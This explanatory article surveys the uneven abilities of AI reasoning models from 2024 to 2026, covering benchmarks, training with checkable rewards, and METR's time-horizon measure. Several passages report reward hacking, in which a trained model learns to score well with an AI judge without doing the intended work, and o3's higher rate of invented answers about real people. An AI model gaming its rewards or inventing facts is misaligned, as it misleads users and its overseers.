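# The uneven abilities of AI reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

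## What an uneven capability profile is

Reasoning models are AI systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer it. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Since then, such models have become very good at mathematics and programming, but they are much weaker at various other tasks, including some that most children can do. A model's capability profile is its performance across many kinds of task. Researchers call a profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the human pattern.

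In early autumn 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The Chinese technology writer 刘必可 (2026) reported in *推荐一个全新的Benchmark* that the solution came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Illingworth (2026) reported in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that in September the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading pictures of analog clocks, got 66.7% of the faces right, compared with 90.7% for people.

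Those two results may come from different models, but the same contrast appears within single models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models short puzzles that most people find easy. On average, the models solved 98% of the mathematical and rule-following puzzles and 83% of those that depended on looking carefully at a picture.

### Models, agents and tests

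A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what text comes next. By predicting repeatedly, it can write an email or a computer program. Its knowledge comes from what people have written down, and Metz (2026) points out in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. That alone is a reason to expect some unevenness in the model's abilities.

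Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by training it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts thousands of problems, and the training makes the methods that led to right answers more likely. The model learns to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This training requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy for a checkable task, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests, and hard for a judgement task, such as choosing a research question.

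A model on its own only produces text. If someone asks it to repair a faulty program, it can only suggest a repair. Software called a scaffold can let it open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again. The scaffold also manages the model's memory and controls when the loop of actions stops. A model that acts over many steps with tools in this way is called an agent. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so an agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold. Elicitation is the work of choosing the prompt, scaffold, tools and computing budget so that a model shows its full ability in a test.

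A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and without one a score of 66.7% on clocks means very little. For ClockBench, Alek Safar drew 180 new clock faces and wrote 720 questions about them. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that five people, a small sample, scored 89.1% on the original test in 2025. The test is also a little harder than reading an ordinary clock, because some of the faces show impossible times. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page explains that a model has to spot these as well as read the others.

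A human baseline depends heavily on who is tested and what they may use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which an AI system scored 80% to 85.5% and 21 physicians averaged 20%. Very few patients see a doctor under the test's conditions, in which generalists worked without search engines or colleagues on cases that a journal had published because they were extreme.

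Selection can also tilt the comparison in people's favour. Kelly and colleagues had four people try each candidate puzzle, kept only those that at least three solved, and then removed more after an audit for ambiguity and errors. Individual accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the puzzles they kept. They also included only puzzles that at least one model had got wrong. A benchmark built this way is good at finding weaknesses but provides little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

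### Moravec, the consultants and Karpathy

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not especially good at it, so their performance is easier for a machine to match.

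The evolutionary explanation fits clock reading fairly well but fits some other cases badly. Coey (2026) objects in *On Jaggedness* that AI has made steady progress on recognising faces, producing language and social cognition, all of which were surely useful to our ancestors. Evolution also explains little about why a model makes mistakes when comparing two decimals.

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about an experiment on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to measure their starting level. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

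About half of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, which the researchers had split into 18 tasks such as generating ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. These tasks were inside the frontier, meaning GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks than those without and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher.

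The remaining consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation than those without it. The task lay outside the frontier, though it was ordinary consulting work and did not look harder than the shoe task.

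The researchers picked the brand case because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment does not measure what share of consulting lies outside the frontier. It does show that skilled people with a direct interest in the answer could not tell where the frontier was, and that some of them followed the model to a wrong answer.

The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from a July 2024 social media post of that title by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI. He used it to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems yet answer wrongly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Other examples were a model that miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier", and models that could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. In people, by contrast, Karpathy wrote that knowledge and problem-solving abilities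 are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

Metz credits Karpathy with coining the term, but he may have been influenced by an earlier phrase, "jagged frontier". *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier phrase. Karpathy cheerfully agreed that he might have come across it.

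Karpathy's post came out about seven weeks before o1, so its examples are failures of models that did not reason at length before answering. Karpathy also thought the flaws were "not fundamental issues" and expected better training to deal with them. People who use the post's phrase as a verdict on AI tend to leave this out.

### Jagged compared with whom?

Nobody is equally good at everything. A brilliant mathematician may be a hopeless cook, and a graph of anyone's abilities would have peaks and dips. "Jagged" therefore has to mean more than uneven, or it would describe everyone and be useless.

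*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing models with groups of people instead of individuals. For each task, it measures how far the model is above or below the human average, in units of how much people differ from one another. The jaggedness index is the spread of these distances across tasks. By this definition, a model is smooth if it is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them.

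Jaggedness therefore depends on both the model and the people it is compared with. If people found long division as easy as recognising a friend, the same pocket calculator would look less remarkable. Morris and colleagues suggest using average adults as the comparison group for some purposes and experts for others, and a model can look superhuman next to average adults but mediocre next to experts.

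There is some direct evidence that people and models differ in which tasks they do well, not just in overall ability. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of puzzle and found a correlation of −0.64, meaning that models tended to do better on the kinds people did worse on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' weakest areas included counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

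That figure needs careful reading because Kelly and colleagues wrote every puzzle to make models fail, the people had only pen and paper, and the human scores cover a larger set of puzzles than the model scores. They therefore compare only the order of difficulty, not the scores themselves. The order seems reliable, since the five models they used while writing the puzzles showed the same broad reversal on the full set.

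### Ability and reliability

A model may be able to do a task and still not do it every time. Two measures separate these. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it measures what a model can do. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and it measures reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

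pass^k = p^k

If a model is right 90% of the time and tries a task eight times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in a hundred million, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. Both numbers describe the same model on the same task, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can each quote an accurate figure to support their view.

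It matters that the attempts are independent. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions on a test right and always gets the other 10% wrong. Its average score is again 90%, but further attempts change nothing, so pass@8 and pass^8, averaged over the test, are both 90%. Repeated attempts at each question can distinguish this model, which lacks a particular ability, from one that has the ability but uses it inconsistently, which an average score cannot do.

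Testers don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Kelly and colleagues ran each puzzle six times, then worked out the chances for four runs drawn at random from those six. If a model got five of the six right, any four runs must include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the failed one, so pass^4 is 33%.

Which measure matters depends on the job. Coey observes that best-case performance counts for more when one success is enough and checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof. A hundred failed proofs waste only computing time if the next one is correct and a program can confirm it. Worst-case performance counts for more when a single failure can do serious harm. Reliability also matters in long tasks, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row and its chance of success is the product of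 its chances at each step. Part of the gap between proving theorems and reading clocks therefore comes from what people ask of the model, since a mathematician can discard bad proofs and someone who wants to know the time usually asks once.

### Stable, shrinking, or a product of training and testing

One hypothesis is that the unevenness is stable. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms", though the research they cite dates from 2013 to 2023, before reasoning models existed. François Chollet, who designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, told Metz that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. If the unevenness is stable, models should improve at least as fast on tasks where they already outperform people as on tasks where they lag behind, and each generation should be weak at the same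 kinds of task. Coey believed in May 2026 that the gap between the best and worst performance was growing, but offered no measurements.

Others think the unevenness is shrinking. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing", and Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have gone. On this view, weak areas should improve relative to the human level faster than strong ones, including on tasks that no developer targeted, and the jaggedness index should fall. A model that already scores 98% on a mathematics test has almost no room to improve on it, so its scores can converge merely because the test lacks harder questions, which would make the unevenness seem to shrink. Someone who looks for absurd failures will probably find a few however smooth models become, which could make the unevenness seem to persist.

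The remaining hypothesis is that the profile reflects training emphasis and elicitation. On this view, models are strong where developers could check answers and chose to train, and they look weaker than they are where testers gave them poor tools or too little computing time. If so, strengths should cluster in checkable tasks, a weakness should disappear soon after developers target it while related weaknesses remain, and a better scaffold should raise some weak scores without new training. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy made a related point in 2026, that people disagree about AI partly because some have tried only the free version of ChatGPT while others use the latest models inside capable scaffolds.

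This last hypothesis is about causes and the other two are about the trend, so it can be true with either. Developers can leave a gap open for years by ignoring it or close it within months by training on it.

Clock reading shows how hard it can be to tell the accounts apart. The best score on ClockBench rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year, so the weakness appears to be shrinking. Illingworth attributes the rise to the benchmark itself, because a clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate unlimited labelled examples. If so, the improvement is good evidence of what developers can fix once they have noticed it, but little evidence about weaknesses nobody has yet built a test for.

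## September 2024 to April 2025: training on checkable answers

The first reasoning models drew much of their strength from training on problems in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but OpenAI did not publish the algorithm.

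The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in enough detail to follow step by step. OpenAI's method may differ in ways that outsiders cannot see.

### How a model learns from checked answers

The general technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because a program verifies each answer.

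To build an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from a language model that had only learned to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples first, but DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit the methods the model could find. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, without advising it on how to reason.

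At each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. The answers differed because a language model picks its next word partly at random. A program then scored them. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so the program could compare it with the known result. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests. The program also rewarded the model for following the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

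The next step is to work out how much better or worse each answer was than the others in its group. This is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group (16 for R1-Zero), and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Leaving out the reward for format, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the words in the four right answers more probable and the words in the twelve wrong ones less probable.

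If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The useful questions are therefore those the model only sometimes gets right.

The update itself has two brakes. Let ρ_i be the new model's probability of writing answer i, divided by the old model's probability. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), maximises the average over the group of

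min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a right answer is 1 + ε times as probable as before, making it more probable brings no further gain, which limits how much 16 attempts at one question can change the model. D_KL measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. DeepSeek used a very small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the course of training.

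During its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It developed these habits without being taught them, because answers containing them were more often right.

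Qualities that the reward didn't measure could get worse or stay poor. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Because every word of an answer is given the same advantage, faulty reasoning that reaches a correct result is also rewarded as much as sound reasoning.

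Researchers would later disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

### More computing time per answer

After training, a developer can also use more computing time on each question, most simply by letting the model write a longer chain of thought. OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against computing time on a logarithmic scale and found a smooth rise, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing time.

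Asking a model the same question many times can also raise its score. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME. The score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when it took 1,000 answers and chose the one ranked highest by a separately trained scoring program.

Voting works only when the right answer is also the most common one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its biology score fell slightly. This is probably because a model that has learned a fact wrongly tends to repeat the same wrong answer, whereas calculation slips differ from one attempt to the next, so the right answer wins the vote.

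In programming contests, a model's score can depend heavily on which of its attempts are submitted. OpenAI gave o1 extra training on code and entered the resulting system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs and used a selection method designed by OpenAI's engineers to choose 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

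The system had therefore written gold-medal programs but could not select them from among its attempts. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so it can be higher than the score a user would get in practice, when one attempt has to be chosen.

The next model, o3, closed some of this gap by checking its own work. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared its output with that of the fast program it meant to submit. No engineer had designed this strategy for it. On the same olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI ran this test after the event, but the problems were newer than the model's training data.

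Some tasks benefit little from longer reasoning. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) that raising the reasoning setting of GPT-5, a later model, above "low" added little to simple retrieval from long documents but helped noticeably with questions about scientific charts. R1 sometimes reasoned at great length about easy questions, a related fault that Guo and colleagues call overthinking.

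### Mathematics, contests, science and software repair

OpenAI's main model before o1 was GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. The o1 launch post compared the two models, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) compared them again on tests of software work. These two posts, the programming paper and the GPT-5 announcement give a fairly full record of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3, released on 16 April 2025.

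| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,673 | 2,724 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 33.2% | 41.0% | 69.1% |

These are historical scores. OpenAI has since deprecated both o1 and o3, and AIME was already close to its ceiling in April 2025.

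In the mathematics row, the o3 figure comes from the 2025 AIME and the others from the 2024 exam. OpenAI later reported a score of 95.2% for o3 on the 2024 exam, but with tools such as a programming language, which make the exam easier. These differences don't affect the conclusion because the change in scores is so large.

On Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests, a rating of 808 is higher than that of about 11% of human competitors, 1,673 is higher than 89% and 2,724 is higher than 99.8%. OpenAI simulated the contests instead of entering them. It used only contests held after the models' training data ended, and also searched for leaked problems. The o3 figure comes from an early version of the model.

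The improvement in science from GPT-4o to o1 varied by subject. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Physics questions generally need more derivation and biology questions more recall, and a chain of thought helps more with derivation than with recall. OpenAI's system card for o1 also lists reasoning data and scientific literature among the key components of the model's training data, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

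SWE-bench Verified provides the weakest comparison of the four. It gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault, then runs hidden tests on the repair. According to the April 2025 *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI tested its earlier models with a scaffold called Agentless and o3 with an in-house scaffold for editing files and debugging. Some of the 28-point gain from o1 to o3 is therefore probably due to the change of scaffold. OpenAI's figures for o1's lead over GPT-4o are also inconsistent. The lead is about 8 points in the GPT-4.1 announcement, but the gains in the programming paper add up to about 17.

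OpenAI wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had used ten times more computing power for both o3's training and its reasoning, and that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model when and how to use tools. A model that can run its own code has a big advantage in software repair.

Other developers were not far behind. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and had a Codeforces rating of 2,029. Anthropic released its first Claude reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, with a reported score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March with 63.8%, according to the technology site Beebom. SWE-bench Verified scores depend heavily on prompts and tools, so small differences between companies mean little.

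Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, which has risen faster for reasoning models than for others. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1, and R1, built on the same base model, scored 139.7. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8. Google's early attempt gained much less. The January 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 136.2, against 135.2 for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 144.6, between o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Apart from DeepSeek's pair, these models may differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the index cannot isolate the effect of RLVR.

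### Writing, facts about people and freelance work

For the o1 launch, OpenAI also asked people to compare anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1, to difficult open-ended prompts. These raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* that the raters preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

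This evidence is modest, since preferences reflect tone and length as well as quality, and the finished o1 might have done better. DeepSeek's tests of intermediate versions of R1 are closer to an experiment. One round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

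A later round mixed reasoning problems with general requests, and for the latter a second AI model supplied the reward by predicting which answers a user would prefer. The AIME score rose only slightly this time, from 78.1% to 79.8%. The gains were larger on the tests of general requests, with AlpacaEval rising from 62.1% to 87.6% and ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%. But DeepSeek had trained the second model on judgements that an AI made using ArenaHard's own prompt format. R1 may partly have learned to write answers that this kind of AI judge rates highly, so the gains don't show that people found its writing so much better.

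Invented facts are a more serious problem. PersonQA is an OpenAI test that asks for publicly available facts about people. The o3 and o4-mini system card gives these results:

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Invented answers | 16% | 33% | 48% |

o4-mini is a smaller model, and OpenAI expected it to know less about the world. The surprise was o3, which was better than o1 at mathematics and code but invented answers twice as often. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct ones and more false ones.

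The figures fit that description. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. Of that 29-point increase, 12 points were correct answers and 17 were invented ones. Accuracy on the questions each model answered fell from about 75% to 64%. So o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but a user had less reason to believe any particular answer.

RLVR is a plausible cause. Under a reward like DeepSeek's, a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn nothing for accuracy, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. Guessing does little harm in mathematics, where a program catches wrong answers, but much more when someone asks about a real person. This is a hypothesis, because OpenAI has not described o3's rewards in that detail and wrote that understanding the cause would take more research. The effect was much smaller on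 SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where o3 invented answers to 51% of questions and o1 to 44%.

The problem is not inherent to reasoning models either. FActScore measures the share of false claims in longer factual answers. o3 had an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4.1, a model without long reasoning that OpenAI released in the same week. GPT-5, a reasoning model released in August 2025, had an error rate of 2.8%. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5 to be more aware of its own limitations.

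The idea that models improve wherever a program can check the answer does not easily explain the results on SWE-Lancer. This benchmark consists of real freelance software jobs with the fees clients paid, and a program can grade the work. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-4o earned $163,000 and o1 $160,000. The small reasoning model o3-mini beat o1 on the 2024 AIME by 87.3% to 74.3%, yet earned only $90,000. An available test is evidently not enough if the developer has not trained the model on that kind of work, or if the model cannot use the tools properly.

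The results changed after OpenAI trained o3 to use tools. On one set of the coding jobs, o3 earned $86,000 and GPT-4.1 earned $34,000. OpenAI corrected faults in the test in July 2025, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

On PaperBench, which tests agents on reproducing published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18%, below o1's 23%. According to the same system card, o3 scored nearly perfectly on the coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews and completed 44% of a set of real code changes that the company's employees had made.

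### Why checkable subjects gained first

The main reason is that the training requires so many judgements. At 512 answers per step, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Marking them at one minute each would take a person more than 40 years of full-time work. A program can compare a number with an answer key with almost no computation, and it applies the same standard every time.

An AI judge also costs little to run, but the model being trained can learn to get high scores from it without doing what the developers wanted, which Guo and colleagues call reward hacking. For this reason, they avoided AI judges for reasoning problems. In R1's final training round of 1,700 steps, they used rewards based on preferences only for the last 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. Developers can therefore train a model much less on essays than on mathematics problems, unless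 someone finds a judge that is harder to exploit.

Checking also has to be fast. DeepSeek had tests for software repair, and it was clear what counted as a correct repair, but the tests were too slow and expensive to run for reinforcement learning on a large scale. Guo and colleagues say this is why R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering.

DeepSeek's base model also helped, because RLVR needs occasional successes to reinforce. The model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues credit with enabling it to produce plausible solutions. A subject with little written material would have been much less promising, even with a perfect checker.

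Developers' measurements were also biased toward checkable subjects. OpenAI chose programming contests as a test partly because they are "objectively gradable", which also makes them good for training. Progress in these subjects was therefore easier to produce and to notice. OpenAI's o1 may also have improved at, say, planning a difficult conversation, and no benchmark would have shown it, although the results on personal writing give little reason to think so.

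Still, some gains reached tasks that look different from contests. On COLLIE, a test of writing text that meets exact constraints a program can check, GPT-4o scored 50.2%, o1 95.3% and o3 98.4%. OpenAI's internal test of difficult instructions drawn from developers' feedback covers format, required content, ordered steps and things to avoid. On that test, GPT-4o scored 29.2%, o1 51.3% and o3 47.4%. The first reasoning model, o1, improved on GPT-4o in both tests, but the much larger training effort behind o3 brought a further gain only on COLLIE, which o1 had already nearly solved.

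 The internal test also includes instructions to admit when information is missing, and o3's readiness to commit itself may have cost it points there.

### Would the gains spread?

Some observers thought everything else would soon follow. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge published *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future*, which listed the games AI had mastered, added code and predicted, "Then the rest will fall." The article also gave the preview's GPQA Diamond score as 87.7%, higher than the 83.3% of the model OpenAI released four months later.

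OpenAI's researchers were optimistic in a more limited way. They took the results on SWE-bench Verified as proof that better reasoning carried over from contests to real software engineering. They also reported results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file projects with no public test cases, where o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 10 points and o1 added another 3. These gains are much smaller than those in contests. Outside software, OpenAI reported that expert evaluators found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult practical tasks, and that o3 was particularly strong in programming, consulting and creative ideas. The announcement does not break the 20% figure down by subject.

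Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek expected models trained this way to surpass people at any task that a program could evaluate effectively, however hard people found it. They expected slower progress where a reliable reward was difficult to build. They thought the next version would fix the model's weaknesses in tool use, since a suitable training environment was easy to make, and they planned to speed up the checking of software work.

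These forecasts rest on different assumptions about whether reasoning is a general skill. If it is, practice at mathematics should improve a model's judgement in business or its choice of research question without further effort. If the gains mostly stay near the training tasks, developers will have to build a new source of reward for each kind of work, which will take a long time for some kinds. The evidence up to April 2025 mostly favours the second view. Although instruction following improved a good deal, writing and freelance work improved little until developers trained models for them or added tools.

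OpenAI's safety evaluators were more cautious about o3 and o4-mini than the company was in its launch posts. They concluded that the models could do well-specified coding tasks competently but performed poorly on open-ended ones. They also noted that a job interview question takes about an hour, whereas a real machine-learning research project takes between a month and more than a year.

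## Spring and summer 2025: measuring the length of task a model can finish

In early 2025 there was no agreed scale for judging whether a model was closer to handling an hour's work or a month's. Ordinary benchmark scores don't provide one, because 70% on one test may be harder to reach than 90% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Others, including the researcher Richard Ngo in 2023, had suggested rating AI this way, but METR actually timed people on a large set of tasks.

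### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. The 66 shortest take a person between one and 30 seconds, and one of these asks which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from a minute to 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, from a collection called RE-Bench.

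For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years' experience. They worked in the same kind of computer environment as the agents. On HCAST, METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. In total, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and METR had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks.

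METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. The payment scheme, for example, made it worthwhile to give up early on a hard task and move on to an easier one. But leaving out these attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, which makes the models look less capable. If METR had judged its human experts by the same method as the models, the experts' time horizon would have been about 1.5 hours, even though they could spend up to eight hours on a task.

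Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task from one hour to two has the same effect as doubling it from four hours to eight.

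### What a horizon of two hours means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates as it tests new models, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The slope on METR's tasks averages roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). These two numbers are enough to estimate GPT-5's chance on a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes:

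log₂(480 / 137) = 1.81

0.6 × 1.81 = 1.09

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.09) = 0.25

The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 87% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 16 hours | 16% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a two-hour horizon sometimes finishes a full day's work and sometimes fails at a 15-minute job. Solving the formula for task length gives the 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times in five. For GPT-5 this is about 28 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

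A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that GPT-5 can do half of them, or that it has an even chance on each. METR found a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If one success is enough (pass@k), repeated attempts could raise its score on these tasks from a half to about two-thirds. A user who needs it to succeed every time (pass^k) could rely on it for only about a third of them, and would have to know which ones.

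A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

The person whose time defines a task's length is also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's own code to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, the maintainer needed five minutes and the contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of work by someone who knew the code well, but the ratio comes from very few problems.

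A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can safely be given any task shorter than two hours. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Taken literally, the formula puts GPT-5's 98% horizon at about a minute and a half, but METR has far too few tasks for that estimate to be reliable. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with well under 1% of them faulty.

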